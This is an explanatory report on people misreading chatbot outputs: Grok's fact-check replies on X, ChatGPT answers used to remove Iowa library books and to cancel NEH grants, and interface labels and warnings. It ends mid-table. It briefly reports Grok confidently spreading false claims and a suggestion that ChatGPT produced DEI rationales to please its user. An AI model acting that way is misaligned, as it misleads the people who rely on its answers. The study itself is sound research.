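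Small audiences limit how far a wrong answer spreads, but they are little evidence of how much readers rely on it. The person most likely to read a reply is the one who asked for it. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether users trusted what they read.

Some people who tag Grok are not looking for information. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the requests, and it labeled about a quarter of them as rhetorical or containing no question. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 corrections made through Grok with 50 that people made directly. Someone who tags Grok to correct an opponent may already be sure of the answer, but probably hopes onlookers will accept Grok's answer.

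Others ask Grok to settle matters that no search could settle. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million tweets from threads involving Grok and found that users often treated it as an "authoritative arbiter" in political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose for competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok narrowly favored one. Taking that answer as a finding would be a clear case of scope misattribution. However, the researchers inferred the arbiter role from thread topics and examples, which don't show whether users accepted Grok's answers.

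The Irish broadcaster RTÉ described a case that provides more direct evidence. In July 2025, Grok wrongly told users that a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. Users repeated the claim and called for the authentic photograph to be flagged as misinformation. They evidently considered the reply conclusive, though nobody knows how typical they were.

### The airport video

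In June 2025, during the first days of a war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who posted it said it was real and challenged viewers to check it with Grok. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* found that users tagged Grok 353 times about the video and it replied 312 times.

Grok contradicted the man when he tagged it, but its answers to other people varied. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of its replies said that Tel Aviv's airport was damaged. The figure rises to 34% if it includes replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute. Some replies cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

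If each reply independently had a 34% chance of confirming the damage, two people asking about the video would have had a 45% chance of getting conflicting answers (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). Someone who saw only one reply could not have known that Grok's answers varied. A published fact-check can also be wrong, but it gives every reader the same answer, so others can find the mistake and correct it for everyone.

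Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance and used it in 67 replies to say the video was fake. A few later replies still called the video real.

A second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, suggests one way such errors arise. In some replies, Grok judged it authentic based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate and gave good evidence that Iran was attacking Israel, but they could not establish where the video came from, and the user wanted to know whether the footage was real.

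Grok's replies were sometimes appropriately cautious. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and they consistently said that Grok could not verify the rumour.

### How a plausible answer passes for a checked one

Most of Grok's replies don't let a reader retrace the check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. A phrase such as "reports confirm" suggests somebody has looked into the claim, but a reader can't tell which reports or whether they concern the same event.

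Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked at how people judge answers like these. Three academics scored replies from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two analysts then scored the same replies themselves before looking for patterns in the evaluators' judgments. There were three rounds:

- Ten questions about real events, with detailed criteria such as coherence and bias.
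- Seven everyday problems, with questions about clarity and satisfaction added.
- Six questions designed to mislead, with a simple form for reporting errors.

The questions in the last round mentioned things that did not exist. When asked about an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources on topics such a summit might have covered. To catch the error, a reader who followed the links would have had to notice that none of the sources mentioned the summit. Le Chat listed the changes introduced by an invented UNESCO charter.

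The evaluators often confused criteria, for instance by treating a relevant answer as a correct one. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted some well-written wrong answers as credible. These were researchers whose job in the study was to judge the answers, and someone scrolling through X has less time and less reason to look closely.

The study is small and did not include Grok. Its tasks and scoring forms changed from round to round, so the evaluators' growing reliance on appearances could be due to tiredness, harder questions or the new forms. The study also did not compare fluent wrong answers with clumsy ones, which would have isolated the effect of good writing. Its results make the mechanism plausible but do not show how often it occurs.

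### Results from 2026

The evidence on newer versions of Grok does not show a clear improvement. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts from early 2026. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. In 2025, the two bots agreed about 79% of the time (52.6 ÷ 66.2), leaving out less clear-cut differences such as one bot giving a mixed verdict. Including those differences lowers the 2025 figure to 52.6%, but makes it less comparable with the 2026 results. The samples and methods also differ, so a modest improvement is possible.

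Grok has continued to make errors during breaking news. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) writes that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. He advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news, but adds that Grok's assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale".

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, including Grok 4, on 2,100 questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the results varied considerably by region, and the chatbots were fragile when the prompts were imperfect. That weakness matters on X, where users often prompt Grok with three words under a post that may be false.

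Published fact-checks improve chatbots' answers, but not reliably. The British charity Full Fact questioned several chatbots before and after publishing its fact-checks. Afterwards, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-checks to answer correctly that some images of Earth were AI-generated, while two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

### When a reply is reasonable evidence

There is a good case for treating Grok's replies as evidence. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. If it is reasonable to learn from professional fact-checks, it seems arbitrary to ignore a source with a similar average benefit.

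No professional or volunteer check is available for most posts. Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed Community Note. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Someone deciding now whether to share a post could sensibly give Grok's reply some weight.

But an average gain in accuracy does not show that readers can tell good replies from bad ones. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines, question a chatbot about them and then rate them again. The researchers gave the chatbots left- or right-leaning sources and instructions. Correct answers moved trust in the right direction even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's, but wrong and inconclusive answers also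 changed trust significantly.

Suppose that every reply moves a reader's belief by the same amount, m, towards whatever it says, and that a share p of replies are right. The average improvement is

m × p − m × (1 − p) = m × (2p − 1)

If 95% of replies are right, the average improvement is 0.9m. If 66% are right, as with the airport video before the note, the average is still 0.32m, even though about a third of readers have become more confident in something false. Both sets of replies would look beneficial in an experiment that reported only the average.

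Fact-checks from AI do not always help readers, either. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. Some readers evidently judged Grok's replies by its political reputation.

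A single reply is therefore a poor verdict, especially when the claim is new, the reply names no source, or the post depends on a picture that nobody has traced. A confident tone does not make up for this. Lenz Research compared several models' verdicts on the same claims and found that a user could learn little from one model's confidence, although the models agreed far more often when all of them were confident. Following a link to a report about the same claim gives a reader better grounds for belief, but searching can mislead when most of the available pages repeat a false story.

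Musk has encouraged X users to rely on Grok for verification, according to RTÉ. But when the Indian fact-checking site Alt News asked Grok whether it was dependable, Grok replied that it was "not a fully dependable standalone source for fact-checking". Users who ask only whether a post is true may never see that warning.

Heavy use of Grok could also weaken the sources that make it accurate, such as Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. They found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at X could have contributed, and Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether it later received a helpful note. But if people write fewer notes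 because Grok has already answered, Grok will have fewer notes to draw on for later fact-checks.

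## ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers, used to remove library books and cancel grants

In 2023 an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT whether about 50 frequently challenged books contained a description of a sex act, and removed 19 of them from its libraries. Two years later, US government officials asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants had anything to do with diversity. They then canceled more than 1,400 grants, including many for which ChatGPT had answered yes. In both cases, an institution's reading of a chatbot's answers affected people who had never seen those answers.

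### Nineteen books in Mason City

In May 2023 Iowa's governor signed a law requiring school library books to be "age appropriate" and free of "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Schools had about three months to comply. Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) describes what the Mason City Community School District did. Bridgette Exman, its assistant superintendent for curriculum and instruction, said that staff could not feasibly read every book. Instead, she and her colleagues took four steps:

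1. They compiled a list of commonly challenged books.
2. They crossed off those that people had challenged for reasons other than sexual content.
3. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?"
4. If it answered yes, they took the book off the shelves and put it in storage.

ChatGPT decided only whether the answer for each book was yes or no. People chose which titles to ask about and decided that a yes meant removal. A book that nobody had complained about stayed on the shelf, whatever it contained.

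The district gave ChatGPT only a book's title, so ChatGPT had to answer from what it had learned about the book in training, which could include reviews, summaries and perhaps passages from the book itself. For a novel that parents had often challenged over sexual content, that material probably included many accounts of their complaints, so some of the answers may have reflected a book's reputation more than its contents.

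Acting on a wrong yes would be over-reliance, because the district had asked ChatGPT exactly what it wanted to know. Exman thought this part of the law was more objective than the part about age, and she had a point, since anyone with the book can check whether it describes a sex act. The bigger leap was in the law itself, which treated a single passage as enough to decide whether a teenager should be able to borrow the book. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, both among the 19 books, depict sexual violence, and the law made no allowance for why an author had included it.

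Popular Science asked ChatGPT about the same 19 books and got different results. ChatGPT classified only four as having explicit or sexual content, six as having mature themes but not necessarily explicit content, and nine as having little or no explicit sexual content. However, the magazine had asked whether the books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", which was not the district's question. A novel can briefly describe a sex act without being explicit, so many of ChatGPT's answers to both questions could be correct.

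When the magazine asked about Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner*, ChatGPT answered that the novel had little or no explicit sexual content, then confirmed in a separate reply that it describes a sexual assault. A librarian who got only one of these replies would probably have kept or removed the book depending on which one it was.

Such inconsistency could lead two districts to remove different books even if they followed the same procedure. Suppose five titles are borderline and ChatGPT answers yes to each 70% of the time. Two districts would then have a 58% chance of getting the same answer for any one title (0.7² + 0.3²) and about a 7% chance of agreeing on all five (0.58⁵).

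Mason City did check some of ChatGPT's answers. Exman, a former English teacher, compared them with her knowledge of some of the books, and a school librarian found nothing surprising in the final list. These checks would have caught an obviously wrong yes but were less likely to catch a wrong no, because the librarian reviewed only the books marked for removal.

Exman also argued that the method kept more books on the shelves. That depends on what the district would have done otherwise. If it would have removed every title on the list, ChatGPT's answers saved up to about 30 books. If staff would have read the books and made their own judgments, there is no reason to think that ChatGPT saved any. Although staff could not have read the whole library, they could have read 50 books in about 400 hours, at eight hours per book, or 20 hours each for 20 staff members.

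The district also needed to be able to show that it had applied a test to each book, and even a wrong answer could help it do that. Exman told Popular Science that the goal was "a defensible process" that would demonstrate a "good faith effort" to obey the law with little time and energy.

### Reasons written by AI

In March 2026, news reports described a school in Greater Manchester, England, that had a list of 193 library titles with reasons written by AI. An AI system could have picked the titles, or it could have supplied reasons for choices somebody had already made. Either way, the finished list would look much the same, as if each title had been assessed separately.

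The chatbot's answer depends on how the prompt is worded. A chatbot asked whether a novel suits 14-year-olds can say that it does. If asked why the novel is unsuitable, it will usually find a reason, because most novels for teenagers or adults contain some violence, sex or cruelty. Reasons produced this way show only that someone could object to the book, which is true of almost any book.

An outsider would need to know what the school asked and whether it kept any books because of the answers to establish that AI chose the titles. Mason City's procedure meets this test, because the district kept the books for which ChatGPT answered no. The same information would show how much AI mattered in New Braunfels, Texas, where a school district also used AI when reviewing library books.

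### How ChatGPT came to sort humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, funds historical research, museum exhibitions, archives and similar work. In the first three days of April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, an authors' organisation and individual grant recipients sued. The case produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, which are much better evidence of how people used a chatbot's answers than anything available about the schools. Judge McMahon's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes what happened.

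In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants and programmes for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to DEI and related subjects.

In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give an explanation, in under 120 characters.

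Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he admitted that he did not know how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications either. ChatGPT had only a summary to work from, and the phrase "at all" made a yes more likely even when the connection to DEI was faint.

Applicants also had good reason to use language that might lead ChatGPT to answer yes. The law that created the NEH directs it to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, and to pay particular attention to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. Applicants would naturally mention whom their projects might include. The table gives some of ChatGPT's reasons for answering yes.

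| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| An exhibition on the history of whaling | It would be inclusive |
| An edition of surviving laws from ancient Rome | It would help people understand Roman history and law |
| Saving radio recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
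| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city rules | The industry had persuaded officials to favour plastics |

The whaling museum's description contained the word "inclusive", but the reason given for flagging the plastics project has no visible connection to DEI. ChatGPT also flagged a grant for a heating system.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have worked out from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation, although chatbots tend to agree with their users. ChatGPT also said no to some descriptions, including one for a programme in West Texas where veterans would discuss literature about war. Researchers could test the two explanations by rerunning the same descriptions with DEI defined and "at all" left out.

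ChatGPT answered no for the West Texas programme because it "focuses on veterans", but yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the discussions would recognise those veterans' contributions. McMahon treats the difference as a distinction based on race. She writes that in hundreds of other cases, ChatGPT's stated reason makes clear that it answered yes solely because the project involved a particular race, sex or other legally protected characteristic.

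### From a yes to a cancellation

Some of ChatGPT's answers were reasonable replies to the question Fox had asked. One grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, the worst outbreak of anti-Black violence in the years after the Civil War. ChatGPT said yes because the massacre had significantly affected Black civil rights. It is fair to say the film relates in some way to diversity, but that doesn't mean it promotes DEI programmes. ChatGPT could also have correctly said yes to a book attacking those programmes, since the book would relate to DEI.

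Cancelling a grant because of a yes therefore meant treating one answer as if it settled several questions.

| Question | Who answered it | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this description relate at all to DEI? | ChatGPT | A short summary and an undefined term |
| Is this a DEI grant? | Fox | ChatGPT's answer |
| Does the grant promote DEI? | NEH staff | Their own review, which had found no connection |
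| Should the government cancel it? | Fox and Cavanaugh | Mainly the DEI label |

NEH staff had already considered a question much closer to the one in the president's order, which was about funding to "provide or advance" DEI. They had found nothing of concern in the grants that Fox submitted to ChatGPT. Fox replaced their answer with ChatGPT's answer to a vaguer question, which it gave with less information than the staff had.

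He copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". The spreadsheet went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald could see that some made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale showed no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

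By the time McDonald saw the explanations, nothing beside them showed how they had been produced. A rationale beside a grant looks like the finding of somebody who has examined the grant. If the column had been headed "ChatGPT's reply to whether the summary relates at all to DEI", McDonald would have known how much weight to give the answers. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

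The yes-or-no answers also left out any difference of degree. The NEH staff's four ratings at least separated a project devoted to DEI from one with a slight connection, while both got the same "Yes" in Fox's spreadsheet.

### How many cancellations depended on ChatGPT

Published counts of the grants that ChatGPT flagged are inconsistent, and two figures from the court record are easy to mistake for that count: the 1,162 descriptions that Fox submitted and the 1,057 grants that he eventually listed as DEI. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that his list combined ChatGPT's answers with grants that NEH staff had flagged. The council was one of the plaintiffs, so its memorandum is advocacy, but it cites the spreadsheets and testimony for these figures.

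DOGE's final cancellation list had 1,477 grants. It spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Cavanaugh confirmed in testimony that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep. If all 1,057 grants with the DEI label were on the cancellation list, the result was roughly this:

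| | Labelled DEI | Not labelled DEI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 1,057 | 420 |
| Kept | 0 | 40 |

Every grant with the label was cancelled, but so were about 91% of the grants without it (420 of 460). For most grants, a different answer from ChatGPT would not have changed the outcome.

This calculation may understate ChatGPT's influence, because it is based only on the final outcome. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox and Cavanaugh reviewed the unlabelled grants only after compiling the DEI list. If they had stopped there, ChatGPT's answers would have determined whether hundreds of projects kept their grants. The label also removed a grant's only chance of being spared, since McDonald could recommend keeping some of the other grants but not those on the DEI list.

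### Whether the answers were only cover

Fox and Cavanaugh may have already wanted to cancel the grants and used ChatGPT to produce excuses. If so, they did not misread its answers, and a clearer display of what the answers meant would not have stopped them.

Before he first met the NEH's leaders, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "equality", but not "white" or "heterosexual". He had also sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of that meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" and suggested that the government could claw back the $322 million still unspent. McDonald understood that the aim was a "clean slate".

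Fox also said that he used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel. Neither he nor the government's lawyers could point to a case in which he had disagreed with a yes and spared the grant. Fox told McDonald that he and Cavanaugh were under "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

Some of the evidence does not fit this explanation. If the answers did not matter, Fox had little reason to give ChatGPT more than a thousand descriptions or to let it answer no. He also made little use of ChatGPT's authority. He did not tell McDonald where the rationales came from. The cancellation letters, which DOGE staff wrote and sent under McDonald's name, did not mention the rationales and said instead that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities. When the case began, the government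 gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. ChatGPT's role emerged only after the judge ordered the government to produce more documents.

Fox's testimony suggests that he sincerely agreed with some of the answers. Asked why the film about the Colfax Massacre counted as DEI, he said that it was "focused on a singular race". He described a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust as "inherently related to DEI". He was testifying in his own defence, but these answers did not help his case, which makes them more believable. On projects like these, ChatGPT's answers matched his own broad idea of DEI, so he did not misunderstand them.

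That explanation works less well for the edition of Roman laws or the concert recordings. There is no evidence in the record that Fox weighed those answers and found them convincing. He and Cavanaugh were in a hurry and most likely did not care whether each answer was right. This carelessness differs from using an answer as cover, which requires some interest in how convincing the answer looks, and from scope misattribution, which requires a belief about what the answer establishes.

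The grants case is therefore weaker evidence of scope misattribution than it first appears. The officials already strongly wanted to cancel grants, and ChatGPT helped them do it quickly and gave them a reason to write beside each title. Scope misattribution may have contributed when they treated "relates to DEI" as "promotes DEI", but they would probably have cancelled most of the same grants without it.

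The Mason City officials were trying to obey a new law and seem to have had no wish to remove particular books, so ChatGPT's answers determined which ones they removed. The chatbot probably had more influence over the decisions on 50 library books than over those on more than 1,400 grants. But Exman wanted a defensible process, so the district could have known the answers were rough and used them anyway. Someone who later learns that the school removed *Beloved* could still take the removal as an expert finding about the book.

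### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the constitutional right to free speech because DOGE had singled out projects for the views it thought they expressed and for their association with the Biden administration. They violated equal protection because DOGE had used characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose which grants to cancel. DOGE also had no legal power to cancel NEH grants, because Congress had given the agency's chairperson authority over its funding.

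The government argued that any discrimination against particular viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so for constitutional purposes the classifications were the government's own. She compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief citing cases that an AI system made up and then blames the software.

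Fox's description of ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step" does not help the government either. Officials either made the final decisions themselves and were responsible for them, or chose to let ChatGPT decide by simply accepting what it produced.

The accuracy of the answers made no difference to the free speech claim. McMahon plainly found many of the classifications absurd, but she held that the government could not cancel a grant on the belief that the project expressed a disfavoured view, whether or not that belief was correct. The ruling does not prohibit agencies from using AI, and the cancellations would still have been unlawful if Fox had read every description himself and sorted the grants by the same criteria.

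McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. The order covers grant recipients across the country, not just the named plaintiffs. It does not require the government to pay the money immediately, because claims for payment under a grant agreement may belong in a different court.

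She did not decide another claim, that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. It was uncertain whether her court had the power to hear that claim, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an agency with the authority and a lawful reason to cancel grants could rely on a one-line answer from a chatbot. It also does not bind judges in other cases, because it came from a trial court.

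## Interfaces that tell users what a system is for

A scope label is wording or a display element that shows users which question an output answers. Fox's spreadsheet of humanities grants didn't have one. Researchers have tested many warnings and a few labels, but they have usually measured whether people trust a system less or decide differently, and rarely whether people know what the output means.

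### Four kinds of information

Existing designs mostly give users one of four kinds of information.

| Information | Example | What a user may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which question the system computed | Netflix's "% Match" score | How accurate the match is |
| What data it used | Links to sources in a chatbot's reply | Whether the sources support the reply |
| How reliable the output is | A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes | Which question the reply answers |
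| What the output does not measure | A note that a chart cannot show which factor matters most | Where to find that out |

A warning can also address none of the four. One of Delphi's disclaimers said its answers shouldn't be used as advice, but didn't explain what the answers were.

Suppose a film site shows "4.2" beside a title with no label. The number could be a prediction of this viewer's rating or an average of everyone's ratings, and each needs its own label.

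| | If 4.2 is a prediction | If 4.2 is an average |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Your likely rating | Average viewer rating |
| Data | From 60 films you rated | From 310 viewers |
| Reliability | Usually within 1 star | Give or take 0.1 |
| Not measured | Not a quality score | Not a guess at your taste |

The label for a prediction would then read: "Your likely rating: 4.2, based on 60 films you rated. Usually within 1 star. Not a quality score."

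To justify "usually within 1 star", the site would have to compare its predictions with ratings from people who had not seen them, since a displayed prediction pulls ratings towards itself. For the average, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × s ÷ √n

where s is how much individual ratings typically vary and n is the number of ratings. If s is 1.1 and n is 310, the margin is about 0.12. This covers only chance variation. If mostly fans rate the film, the average could be a full star too high and the margin would look the same.

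The last part of the label, which says what the number doesn't measure, is the hardest to write because the possible list is almost endless. The site has room to rule out only one or two misreadings, so it needs to find out which ones its users make. Netflix's subscribers often mistook a prediction for an average, so "not an average" might have helped them more than "not a quality score".

### Alerts on biased search rankings

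Epstein and colleagues tested alerts in their 2017 election experiments, and the results are some of the clearest evidence that an interface can reduce a ranking's influence. Participants, most of them American, had up to 15 minutes to research David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. For two-thirds of them, the search engine put all 15 pages favouring one candidate ahead of the 15 favouring the other.

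A third of the participants saw no alert. Another third saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and the rest saw the banner plus a marker beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

| | No alert | Banner | Banner and markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| People who showed awareness of the bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |

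The markers reduced the effect further without making significantly more people aware of the bias. They seem to have worked by changing what people read. The banner warned people that something was wrong with the list, but the markers also showed them where to find the other side. People who could see the slant switch at the 16th result spent more time on pages there and clicked more of them.

Noticing the bias did not protect people who saw no alert. Among them, support for the favoured candidate grew by 67.9% in those who noticed the bias and 36.8% in those who did not. Some of those who noticed may have concluded that the web in general favoured that candidate, mistaking a slanted list for a fair sample. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their measure of awareness was rough. They asked whether anything about the results had bothered people, then searched the comments for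 words such as "biased", so they will have missed anyone who noticed the bias but wasn't bothered by it.

Four people had rated every page for bias before the experiment began. A real search engine would need such ratings for any contested query, and users would have to trust whoever supplied them.

### General notices on chatbots

Companies commonly put a fixed notice near a chatbot's replies. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three such notices on 2,610 people. Participants discussed real disputes with a flattering chatbot like the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, a version of the older model GPT-4o. One group saw no notice. Each of the others saw one of these above the chat throughout:

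- A statement that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- A warning that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong.
- The same warning, plus a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain statement had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. A fall of 0.11 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

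Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change perceptions but do not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. However, the two effects they measured were almost the same size. Perceived objectivity fell by a statistically significant 0.11, while people's belief that they were right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not significant.

The team had also decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results, two for each warning, only the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends met that criterion. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly, though a large benefit is unlikely.

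The warnings were also too mild, since the chatbot had instructions to always take the user's side. Someone could believe that it "may" flatter people and still think it was right to agree this time. Ibrahim and colleagues point to earlier research in which people accepted that a bias affected others but doubted that it affected them.

A notice might even increase trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer. One person said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The study provides little evidence beyond such comments. It found no significant difference between disclaimers in different positions, but it mainly measured how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. Those who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out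 of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one.

### Uncertainty within a reply

A notice beside every reply doesn't help users decide which replies to doubt, but hedges within replies can if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are wrong, and the chatbot adds "I'm not sure" to 12 of those and to 8 of the 80 correct ones. Then 60% of the hedged replies are wrong (12 of 20), compared with 10% of the rest (8 of 80). If it instead hedged on a fifth of the correct replies and a fifth of the wrong ones, 20% would be wrong in both groups, and users would learn nothing from the hedge. Lenz Research found that one model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, so real hedges may be closer to this second case.

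Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied other cues that vary from one reply to the next. In an experiment with 308 people, a supporting explanation made participants rely more on a chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions gave readers a reason to doubt that particular answer, although no designer would add them on purpose.

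The questions had objective answers, so the experiment measured over-reliance. A hedge about accuracy doesn't help a user who has misunderstood what question the system is answering. For example, "I'm about 70% sure this novel is good" leaves open whether the model is estimating the book's merit, its reputation or what a typical reader would think of it.

Researchers also need to know what people do after reading a hedge. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares more and less detailed ways of expressing uncertainty. It records whether people accept the chatbot's answer, whether they get the question right, and how long they take. It also records whether they open the chatbot's links or search for themselves. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" and then checks has used the hedge well, even if they end up agreeing with the chatbot.

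### Several views instead of one

Alternating the two candidates' pages removed the effect in the election experiments. That result was nearly guaranteed, because neither candidate's pages came first as a block. Alternation also suits a contest between two candidates better than a question with a right answer, such as whether vaccines are safe, where it would give false claims half of the places.

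Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and others that resembled this situation. Half of the search results favoured vaccination and half opposed it, in random order. General warnings about misleading information had little or no effect on people's knowledge and attitudes unless they came with clear factual information.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could give several perspectives on a dispute, or ask the user questions before taking a side, but they tested neither idea. A user who saw several perspectives would learn that people disagree, but not whether the chatbot had weighed the arguments or just listed the ones that appear most often in its training text. The user could then take the list for a balanced survey of opinion.

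### The Explanation Navigator experiment

In September 2026, Xuan and colleagues tested whether an interface can teach people what an output does not show. In their baseline results, most people drew conclusions that a chart about a credit decision could not support. Those results came from a larger study of how such mistakes arise and how to correct them.

The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each person looked at three displays about one applicant, one at a time: a bar chart of how each fact affected the score, curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed, and the smallest set of changes that would have earned a higher score.

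For each display, they answered four questions: which three facts mattered most, whether a particular fact helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single display gave enough information to answer all four.

All nine participants judged which facts mattered most from the shape or steepness of the curves. Seven assumed that the facts in the smallest set of changes were the most important. Four thought the bar chart showed which way to change a fact, and one of them reasoned that facts with a negative effect must be too low. This reasoning can be badly wrong, because if having many loans lowers a score, taking out more could lower it further.

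Next, the researchers showed all three displays side by side, which together contained the answers to all four questions. People often stuck to their preferred display and used the others to confirm what they already believed. The researchers then tried a chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable chart, but it did not explain why the first chart was unsuitable, and many of the misunderstandings persisted. One person who had read about the correct chart said they would still rather use the curves.

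Explanation Navigator adds the missing explanation. When a user asks a question, the chatbot takes up to four steps:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it explains why.
4. It shows a chart that can answer the question.

It does this by describing each chart's purpose, how the software produces the chart, and what nobody can conclude from it. These descriptions roughly match three parts of the film label but leave out reliability.

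In the online experiment, people saw either the bar chart or the curves, with a brief note on what the display communicated. A third of them had nothing else, a third could also question a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and a third could question the full version. Everyone first studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then took the ten-question test, on two new applicants, without the chatbot. The table gives the share of the six unanswerable questions to which people correctly answered "cannot tell".

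| | Bar chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
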